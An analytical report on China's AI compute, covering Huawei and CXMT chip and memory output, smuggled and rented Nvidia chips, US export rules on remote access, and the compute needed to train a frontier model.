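The 240,000 figure depends heavily on timing. SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT would devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2026, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches that rate only at the end of 2026, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Without those two assumptions, the figure would be about four times as large. The assumptions are reasonable, but they mean that much of the memory CXMT started making in 2026 will appear in chips in 2027.

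There is no shortage of buyers. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, The Straits Times reported. That is half of Epoch AI's estimate of 950DTs for the year.

### From a memory shortage to slower chips

China could do little with its own HBM in 2026. Nvidia's lead is about 25-fold when the count includes Chinese chips that use foreign HBM or slower memory, but it rises to nearly 200-fold when only chips with Chinese HBM are counted. Epoch AI splits this larger gap into two factors that multiply together. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM, after allowing for yields, and its chips have 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte.

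The balance changes by 2028:

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei, counting only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total compute | About 200× | About 100× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

CXMT's HBM lines would reach 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028, and its yields would improve, but Nvidia's chips would get much faster in the meantime. Huawei would make just under 1 million H100e a year from Chinese HBM, about 1% of Nvidia's output and little more than it made from all sources in 2026. The gap between Huawei and Nvidia in memory bandwidth is smaller, which should help Huawei somewhat with inference.

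The 2028 figure for compute per gigabyte is especially uncertain because it depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in its planned Rubin Ultra chip. Early reports put this at 1 terabyte, but Epoch AI assumes 256 GB because Nvidia is short of memory too, and using less per chip lets it make more chips from the same supply. If Nvidia went back to 1 terabyte, its lead in total compute would be closer to 25-fold. In Epoch AI's own range of estimates, the lead stays above 20-fold throughout.

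Epoch AI's baseline also leaves out smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory, which Huawei may keep making. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei will launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and a 960PR in the third. If the 960PR uses slower memory, as the 950PR does, Huawei could make far more than 1 million H100e in 2028. Epoch AI had seen no sign in the memory specifications on Huawei's roadmap that the company would keep making such chips.

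The new schedule could narrow the gap between individual chips as well. Epoch AI compared Nvidia's Rubin with Huawei's 950 and expected Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. If the 960DT arrives on time and doubles the 950's speed, the ratio would be closer to nine. But an earlier launch does not give Huawei more wafers or memory. Huawei admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

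Epoch AI tested two cases that are more favorable to Huawei. In the first, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply to it. That would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible, and would raise Huawei's output to about 11 million H100e, only 11% of Nvidia's. In the second, Chinese companies expand memory production quickly, devoting 18 times as many wafers to HBM at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. Epoch AI calls this calculation rough because it has to guess the specifications of a chip that Huawei has not described.

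Even 18 million would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. But it would be about twenty times Huawei's output in 2026 and more than half of Nvidia's in the same year.

### LogicFolding

Huawei plans to catch up in the long run by stacking dies. LogicFolding splits a circuit between two stacked logic dies, bonded copper pad to copper pad. This fits more transistors into the same footprint and replaces some long wires with short vertical connections. Huawei might later stack memory on logic in the same way. Memory now connects along the edges of a logic die, so doubling the die's width and height quadruples its area but only doubles the room for memory connections.

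Huawei is trying the method on phone processors first. It reports that its folded 2026 phone chip has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than the previous one. It also reports 41% lower power use and a 13% higher clock speed, but it measured these at different settings, so a phone cannot have both at once. The first folded Ascend is due in 2030. By 2031, Huawei wants to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by stacking 5 nm-class dies.

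Moving die stacking from phones to AI chips will be hard. When a factory bonds two whole wafers, it cannot avoid pairing good dies with bad ones, so the yield of the stack is roughly the square of the yield of a single die. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of the two-die stacks will. If 12% of 800 mm² AI dies work, between 1 and 2% of the stacks will, before counting bonding failures. Heat is another problem, since a phone processor uses perhaps 10 watts and an AI chip uses hundreds.

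China can buy most of the machines it needs to stack two layers of logic, including the wafer bonders. Export controls cover the tools that fill the vertical connections with copper, but those tools matter more for stacks of three or more layers. Nvidia is reportedly planning to stack logic in 2028, two years before the first Ascend chip that uses LogicFolding, and TSMC would make Nvidia's dies on a much denser process than Huawei's. LogicFolding could help Huawei a great deal in the 2030s without closing the gap with Nvidia.

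### Could SMIC become the bottleneck?

Epoch AI's forecasts through 2028 assume that SMIC can supply enough logic dies for all the memory. If it cannot, they are too high.

In 2025, Patel and colleagues thought SMIC had ample capacity but expected the supply of Chinese HBM to limit Huawei to about 300,000 910Cs in 2026. They calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million with enough memory. Their estimate of 300,000 is close to Epoch AI's 240,000, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI uses data on CXMT from SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm. Epoch AI's total is five times larger, mostly because it includes chips with slower memory and the last of the stockpile. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models.

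The yield formula gives a rough idea of how many wafers Huawei needs. Epoch AI's estimate includes about 1.07 million 950-series chips. At the defect density in its phone example, and with a fifth of packages failing, these would take roughly 4,000 wafers a month. That is well under a tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity by Patel and colleagues' estimate, or about a fifth if capacity is nearer 20,000 wafers a month. Five million 910Cs would take about 55,000 wafers a month, almost all the advanced wafers Patel and colleagues think SMIC could make in 2026. Their figure of 5 million assumes unlimited memory and no other customers for those wafers.

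SMIC has many other customers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026), a commentary in the technology newspaper Digitimes, describes SMIC's 7nm capacity as a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. Phone processors need the same production lines and have been better business for SMIC because their small size improves yields. A small designer may therefore struggle to get wafers even while memory limits the country's total output.

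SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026), though most of that capacity is for older kinds of chip. In November, SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the industry expected a severe shortage of capacity in 2027, lasting until at least the middle of 2028, according to Ma. Zhao thought the supply of memory for AI might then catch up with demand while processors remained scarce. SMIC has reason to predict shortages because it is raising its prices, but Zhao's forecast fits Epoch AI's view that memory will matter less by 2028.

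If memory does become plentiful, Huawei's output will depend on how fast SMIC can expand. According to TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), Chinese designers could get reasonable yields and large volumes if SMIC doubles its wafer capacity and they combine smaller dies with advanced packaging.

A new American rule may increase competition for SMIC's wafers. Chip factories and packaging companies already have to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The new rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, gives them fewer ways to show this when the US government has not approved or authorised the chip's designer, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That makes it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made abroad. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic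 Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reports that Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame all emphasised their Chinese suppliers after the announcement. An analyst told Yicai that even designers with enough orders might have to reconsider when they could get chips made and on what scale.

### Other designers and Huawei's market share

Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and Hygon also design AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the AI compute that Chinese companies produce. On that assumption, all the others together would add about 220,000 H100e to Huawei's 880,000 in 2026, for a national total of 1.1 million.

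Faster growth at these companies would not necessarily raise the total, because they compete with Huawei for CXMT's memory and SMIC's wafers. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as its rivals grow. These rivals are already short of memory. Reuters reports that Cambricon, MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX and Huawei raised their prices by 20 to 50% in 2026.

Market share is a poor measure of how many chips China has. Suppose Chinese companies buy 2.4 million AI chips in a year, 800,000 of them from Huawei, giving it a one-third share. If Nvidia's sales then collapse and the market shrinks to 1.5 million, the same 800,000 chips give Huawei a 53% share, even though China receives 900,000 fewer chips. Huawei could hold 50 or 60% of the market during a severe shortage, partly because the shortage makes the total market smaller.

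Tom's Hardware reports that Bernstein analysts put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at 66% in 2024 and thought it could fall to about 8% in the coming years. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in 2026 that it had already dropped to zero. Market shares depend on whether analysts count chips or revenue, and price rises like Huawei's increase its share of revenue without adding any compute. Sales within China also exclude the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

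## Imported, smuggled and rented chips

Chinese-made chips provide only about a third of the compute available to Chinese companies. The rest comes from foreign chips, mostly Nvidia's, which the companies have bought legally, obtained through smugglers or rented abroad. The most detailed count, *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by the technology newsletter ChinaTalk, put the total at about 2.8 million H100e in spring 2026, but ChinaTalk is confident only that this is right to within a factor of ten. Rented chips were the largest and least certain part of the total, and a US rule of November 2026 now restricts them.

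### What the export rules have allowed

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions covered Nvidia's A100, which Chinese companies had been buying since 2020. The limits depended on how fast a chip did arithmetic and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia therefore designed the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly but calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100. Chinese companies could buy them for a year.

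BIS then set much stricter limits on chips' arithmetic speed, which took effect on November 17, 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth. The US stopped its sale in April 2025, and Nvidia sold none in China the following quarter, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

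In December 2025 Washington decided to allow sales of a stronger chip, the H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of refusing licences for these sales with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register let a company ship China at most one chip for every two of the same model it ships to American customers. Buyers must also stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

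McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Because the H200 calculates as fast as the H100, that many would also have doubled ChinaTalk's total. But the Chinese government refused to let H200s into the country, and ChinaTalk left the pending orders out of its count.

The rules on Chinese companies outside China were less clear. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operates, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system introduced in the last days of the Biden administration. Some exporters could take this to mean that the older requirement had lapsed too. On May 31, 2026, BIS (2026)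 issued guidance confirming that the requirement still applied. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had gone to such companies in the meantime. The guidance let data centres keep using the chips they already had.

### Counting the chips

ChinaTalk added up four sources:

| Source of compute | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
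|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. It relies mainly on Epoch AI's estimates for each chip model. The 1.5 million H20s make up about three quarters of the chips but less than half of the compute. ChinaTalk thinks an H20 is arguably better than an H100 for inference, so counting in H100 equivalents understates how many users these chips can serve.

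Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese companies. Alibaba comes second, with 470,000 chips that together equal only 70,500 H100s. Not all of this is home-made, because Huawei used logic dies from TSMC as well as from SMIC. The Huawei chips in the count contain about 1.9 million logic dies, fewer than Huawei obtained from TSMC, so the foreign share could be large, but it is unknown.

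ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate combines figures for 2024 and 2025, both based on very thin evidence. For 2024 it uses the median estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which was 140,000 chips with a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025 ChinaTalk ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which drew values 200,000 times from a plausible range for each unknown. The median result was 312,000 H100e, up from 240,000 before news broke of an alleged plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. That one case raised the estimate by 30%, which suggests that the estimate depends heavily on what investigators happen to have found.

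By these figures, smugglers brought in about as much compute as legal sellers did. This is plausible because most legal sales were of older or deliberately weakened chips, while smugglers have reason to carry the best ones. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China illegally in one quarter of 2025, and that the most popular was the B200, which is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. But buyers cannot ask Nvidia to repair smuggled chips, which may make large clusters of them harder to run.

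ChinaTalk's figure for rented chips came from a second simulation. The biggest variable was a site in Johor, Malaysia, involving ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. ChinaTalk added ranges for Alibaba and Tencent projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia and for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, plus a multiplier for undiscovered sites. It asked the four main American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say.

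Chinese companies can probably use rented chips abroad for large training runs. The chips need fast links to one another, but the developer can be on another continent. ChinaTalk doubts that such training would work, because of the delay in sending data so far. A reader disputed this under the article for the same reason, and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. Graylin's report that Chinese labs train frontier models on Blackwell chips abroad also contradicts ChinaTalk's view.

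ChinaTalk appears to have calculated the range for the total by adding up the four low ends to get 1.8 million and the four high ends to get 4.8 million. If the errors are independent, all four estimates are unlikely to be too high or too low at once, so the 90% range should be narrower. But the simulations' inputs are partly guesses, and the true uncertainty about them may be wider than the ranges ChinaTalk chose.

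A Chinese government speech, linked in another comment on the article, provides a rough check on ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million H100e for chips inside China. The speech reportedly put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, where a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic but only 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit, so the check is of little use without knowing which.

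### Estimating demand instead

In a companion article, also titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino estimated China's compute from the work that Chinese AI systems do. Corvino also arrived at 2.8 million H100e, and the two authors did not compare numbers until both had finished.

Corvino estimated that serving all of China's AI users takes 237,000 H100e running continuously. Companies that use models through APIs account for about 50,000 of these. Some 300 million casual users account for only about 1,000, because a few short questions a day take little compute. Corvino assigned 45,000 to surveillance, military and industrial systems and was least confident in that number. If chips that serve users are busy 55% of the time, China would need 431,000 H100e installed.

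To estimate training needs, Corvino started with DeepSeek's report that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. Corvino raised this by half, suspecting that Chinese labs understate their compute, then scaled it up to cover the whole industry's training and experiments for a year. The total was about 298 million H100e-hours. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each chip provides 2,336 hours, so the work takes about 128,000 H100e. Training and inference together need about 558,000 H100e.

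Corvino then divided by 20%, a guess at the share of all China's chips in use at a given moment, to reach 2.8 million. Corvino considers anything from 10 to 30% plausible, which would give totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

The calculation also seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that sit idle between requests or between training runs. By Corvino's figures, only about 271,000 H100e are working at an average moment, with 237,000 on inference and 34,000 on training when averaged over the whole year. Dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million, half the published total. The agreement between the two articles therefore only weakly confirms ChinaTalk's count. Corvino's estimate is better evidence for the undisputed claim that China needs at least half a million H100e.

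### Why estimates of China's share differ

ChinaTalk describes 2.8 million H100e as about an eighth of the world's AI compute, which Epoch AI put at 20 million, but the share is 14%, nearer a seventh. Epoch AI has published lower figures for China, of just over 5% for the compute that Chinese companies own and about 10% based on customs data.

These figures count different things. In ChinaTalk's estimate, legal imports and Chinese-made chips come to about 7% of the world total. Adding smuggled chips, some of which should appear in customs data, raises the share to 9%, and adding rented chips raises it to 14%. The 5% figure is the most useful for judging what China would keep if it lost access to foreign data centres, though it probably misses many smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's 14% is better for judging what Chinese developers could use in spring 2026. It is not comparable with other countries'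 shares of ownership, because a chip that ByteDance rents from Oracle would then count twice.

The largest known sites differ even more than these shares, which cover whole countries or industries. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had 81,000 H100e in November 2026 and cost $6.4 billion. The data centre runs Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and the estimate is based on satellite images, an analysis of the cooling equipment and Huawei's disclosures. Epoch AI puts the site's capacity at about 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 would then have almost 1.2 million H100e, more than all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count.

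A site of Horinger's size would have been close to the world record in August 2024, when the largest data centre that Epoch AI tracked had about 80,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028. The record has doubled every seven months since 2024, and would roughly quadruple by early 2028 if the trend continued. Horinger lags behind the record mainly because Huawei makes too few chips, though its chips also do less computation for the power they use. Chinese companies can avoid both problems by renting Nvidia chips abroad, so Horinger is a poor guide to the largest cluster they can use.

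### What trade statistics show

SemiAnalysis thinks more restricted chips have reached China than ChinaTalk's median suggests. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the amount at more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips, measured by the electricity they draw. Nvidia's eight-chip servers draw up to about 10 kilowatts with H100s and 14 with B200s. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts would be roughly 1.2 million H100e if all the chips were H100s, or 2.1 million if all were B200s. ChinaTalk estimated 452,000, but its count of smuggled chips stopped at the end of 2025.

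The public evidence comes from customs records. China records where imported goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships its exports. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, China records an import from Taiwan and Taiwan records an export to Malaysia. China's recorded imports of servers from Taiwan are worth 75 times as much as Taiwan's recorded exports of servers to China.

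This gap mainly shows that servers travel through other countries, which is often legal. The customs category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge both points and rely on price. Servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and the average rose sharply in 2026. Ordinary servers cost far less, so many of these were probably AI servers, but the average price does not identify the chips inside them or show which shipments lacked a licence.

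The trade records also account for only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. If all of it went on eight-chip servers at $400,000 each, it would have bought 27,500, drawing about 0.4 gigawatts. With B200s, these servers would provide about 550,000 H100e. Adding ChinaTalk's 452,000 from earlier years gives about 1 million, close to the 1.2 million at the bottom of the SemiAnalysis range.

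The rest of the claim depends on SemiAnalysis's subscriber data, which outsiders cannot check. For example, Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States, which would not appear in the figures for Southeast Asia. Their evidence makes ChinaTalk's median look low for the end of 2026, but it does not establish the full 1.5 gigawatts.

### The rule on rented chips

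Renting was legal because BIS did not consider providing computing power over a network to be an export. It took that position in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A company in Beijing could therefore use an H100 in Malaysia without anyone needing a licence, even though exporting the chip to Beijing required one.

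BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on November 19. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo, but it does not ban renting. BIS wants to stop those companies using American chips "to train advanced SI models", where SI stands for super intelligence. In its press release, BIS (2026) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is unusual for an export control.

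The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s or 300 B200s. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies to all the covered compute at one data centre, or at several that are linked to work as one. 750 H100s would be enough to repeat the reported training run of DeepSeek-V3, a late-2024 model, in about five months. A developer could also rent smaller amounts from several unlinked data centres, although that would make a single large training run much harder.

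The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows when it ships the chips, but a later change of use can also require a licence, for example if a data centre buys chips for European customers and then wants to use them for Chinese ones. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they may "face future export restrictions". This is a strong reason to comply for a company that plans to keep buying Nvidia chips, but a weaker one for a company that already has all the chips it needs.

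BIS made a large exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see online. It reasons that they "do not pose the same national security threat" as other uses. ByteDance and Alibaba both depend on such systems, so they may be able to keep much of their foreign compute. But the same chips can train language models, and data centre owners and BIS will find it hard to confirm that a customer uses them only for recommendations.

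The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be passed on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the shipments. Oracle could therefore send chips to Malaysia for its other customers without a licence, but would still need one to use them to provide ByteDance with more than the threshold.

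Data centres inside the United States appear to be the biggest gap in the new restriction. BIS describes it as covering chips sent to "overseas data centers", and Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in America and use them from abroad. The rule may change, since BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged.

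Even so, suppliers reacted within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in Chosun Biz, a South Korean business newspaper, that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data centre owners with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put related loans on hold.

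The rule matters most for growth in rented compute. Before it took effect, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that Chinese companies would rent 1 million H100e abroad at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. ChinaTalk had already counted about 1 million in the spring, so the starting point is uncertain. But the projected increase of 1.8 million is well above the 1.1 million H100e that Chinese chipmakers were likely to produce in 2026. If the rule prevents most of that increase, Chinese developers will miss out on more compute than those chipmakers were likely to add in 2026, even if they keep every chip they rent today.

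Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation from Congress and name two bills, neither of which was law in early December 2026. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export-control law to the remote use of chips, so the government could regulate it directly instead of through shipments of new chips. The MATCH Act targets chipmaking machines. The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were also considering stricter chip controls for the annual defence bill and were seeking President Trump's approval.

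## Whether China has enough compute for a frontier model

Chinese companies have enough chips to train a model as large as most of those Anthropic released in 2026. Training one would take 1 to 2% of the 2.8 million H100 equivalents they could use in spring 2026, by ChinaTalk's estimate. It is much less clear that any single company has enough chips to also run the experiments needed to develop such a model, serve it to users and train a larger successor soon afterwards.

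### What Anthropic disclosed

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on how the company's models had improved. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that many took far fewer. According to backslashN, the figure includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning. It covers single training runs and excludes the experiments that came before them.

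The statement covers most released models and no unreleased ones. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, points to three internal models in Kaplan's charts, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models on the forum LessWrong, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest released models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He suggests 3 × 10²⁶ as a possible figure for Fable 5.0.

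McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. Nesov had, and explained why. Nesov used to put the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is what the usual rule gives for 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter:

6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3 × 10²⁶

Nesov inferred the parameter count partly from Anthropic's profit margins, assuming that its chips ran at 60 to 70% utilisation when serving users. If utilisation is lower, a smaller model would explain the same costs. Nesov now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The number of tokens grows with the number of parameters, so doubling the parameter count quadruples the compute estimate.

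Other estimates start from the hardware. A comment under *my picture of the present in ai* suggested that Mythos might have 10 trillion total parameters, partly because Google's TPUv7 chips come in pods of 9,216 with 192 GB of memory each. But a developer does not have to build the largest model its hardware can run.

Chinese developers might need more than 10²⁶ operations to make an equally good model. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors and credits better algorithms with much of the recent progress. Anthropic has an interest in looking efficient, though publishing the figure also gave its competitors useful information.

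### How many chips the run would take

An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation it performs about 396 trillion a second, or 3.1 × 10²¹ operations over 90 days. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore need about 32,500 H100s, or 1.2% of 2.8 million.

Utilisation of 40% is probably optimistic. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the chip-hours used to train several open models, and utilisation can be calculated for two of them. Olmo 3.1 has 32 billion parameters, all active, and was trained on 6.1 trillion tokens in about 1.376 million H100-hours, which implies 24% utilisation. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens in 6 million hours on H200s, which calculate as fast as H100s. This implies just under 30%. Frontier companies may do better than these two teams, but 25% is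 a reasonable assumption for a Chinese developer, and it is the midpoint of the 15 to 35% that Denain and Wu assume for the H800.

At 25%, the run needs about 52,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's Ascend 950DT is about half as fast as an H100, so the run would take about 103,000 950DTs, or 43% of the 240,000 that Huawei can build in 2026 with Chinese memory.

These results assume that the developer uses 16-bit arithmetic throughout, finishes in 90 days and has every chip from the first day. The 950DT figure also assumes that Huawei's chips reach the same utilisation as Nvidia's. Taking 180 days would halve the number of chips needed, and using 8-bit arithmetic throughout could do the same. Reinforcement learning increases the number needed because it uses chips inefficiently. If it made up a third of the operations and ran at 10% utilisation, the whole run would need about 78,000 H100e.

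Larger models change the answer more than any of these assumptions. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations:

| Operations | H100e needed for 90 days | Share of 2.8 million H100e | Or Ascend 950DTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 52,000 | 1.9% | 103,000 |
| 3 × 10²⁶ (possible figure for Fable 5.0) | 156,000 | 5.6% | 309,000 |
| 1.5 × 10²⁷ (guess for Anthropic's next model) | 780,000 | 28% | 1.5 million |

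All these figures assume 25% utilisation. Nesov's two numbers are educated guesses, and Nesov's earlier guess about Opus was about four times too high. Even so, they show how quickly demand could outgrow the compute China has. A run on 780,000 H100e would occupy the equivalent of nearly 90% of the compute Huawei will produce in 2026.

The chips for one training run also generally have to be at one site or a few neighbouring ones. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, with about 81,000 H100e, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days if Huawei used the whole site for one run. It would need almost six months for 3 × 10²⁶, which is slow but possible, and nearly two and a half years for 1.5 × 10²⁷. Chinese companies may have access to larger clusters abroad.

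### What Chinese developers have trained

The best-documented Chinese models are much smaller than 10²⁶ operations. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion active parameters that DeepSeek pretrained on 45 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger model, V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters. The token count for V4-Pro in this table is an assumption, copied from V4.1-Flash:

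| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 45 trillion (assumed) | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |

By this estimate, DeepSeek could have pretrained V4.1-Flash in 90 days on about 2,200 H100e. The table leaves out reinforcement learning, which could add a lot, and most of the compute for attention. It also doesn't show how much compute Moonshot used for Kimi K3, K2's successor, or how much Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance used for their latest GLM, Qwen and Doubao models. Any of these models could have used more.

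V4-Pro would probably meet the compute threshold that Anthropic proposes for regulating large developers. Since June 2026, the company has recommended that the rules start at 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, IT之家 reports.

A small training run doesn't prove that DeepSeek lacked the chips for a bigger one. The company trained V4.1-Flash on about 2,800 tokens for every active parameter. That takes a lot of compute for a model of this size, but the finished model needs little compute to run, and DeepSeek says its main aim was to lower the cost of serving AI agents. A company with few chips and many users has good reason to make that choice, but so does one that wants to undercut its competitors. DeepSeek also reports that V4.1-Flash, before its later training, was about as good as V4-Pro at coding and reasoning, so V4-Pro's larger training run had not given it a lasting advantage in those areas.

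### Experiments cost more than the final run

When MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, they disclosed how much they had spent on compute for R&D. Denain and Wu compared a year of this spending with the cost of the final training runs for the models each company released over a year starting one quarter later. They used the later period because companies pay for most of the work before a model comes out. They estimated the number of operations in each run and converted it into dollars, using 50,000 simulations to allow for uncertainty about utilisation, rental prices and the size of some models.

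Final training runs took 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million budget and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million budget, compared with about a tenth of OpenAI's much larger one. The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released.

MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share is about 12%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12% figure is probably too low, because Denain and Wu could not remove the video experiments from the total. Z.ai's 12.3% may be too high, because the company disclosed what it paid other firms for compute but not the cost of its own machines.

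Denain and Wu also considered whether companies behind the frontier can skip many experiments. A follower can read papers, study its competitors' models and avoid ideas that failed elsewhere, so it should use a larger share of its compute on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to test it reliably. If followers do need fewer experiments, China could stay close behind the frontier with much less compute than the leaders.

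These ratios give a rough estimate of the compute a full development programme would need. Using 52,000 H100e for 90 days equals using about 12,800 for a year. If a developer trains one such model a year and spends 10 to 23% of its R&D compute on the final run, it needs between 57,000 and 134,000 H100e all year. Serving users as well would double that if the company split its compute evenly between R&D and inference, as OpenAI did in 2025. China's 2.8 million H100e would be enough for at least ten such programmes if the chips did nothing else.

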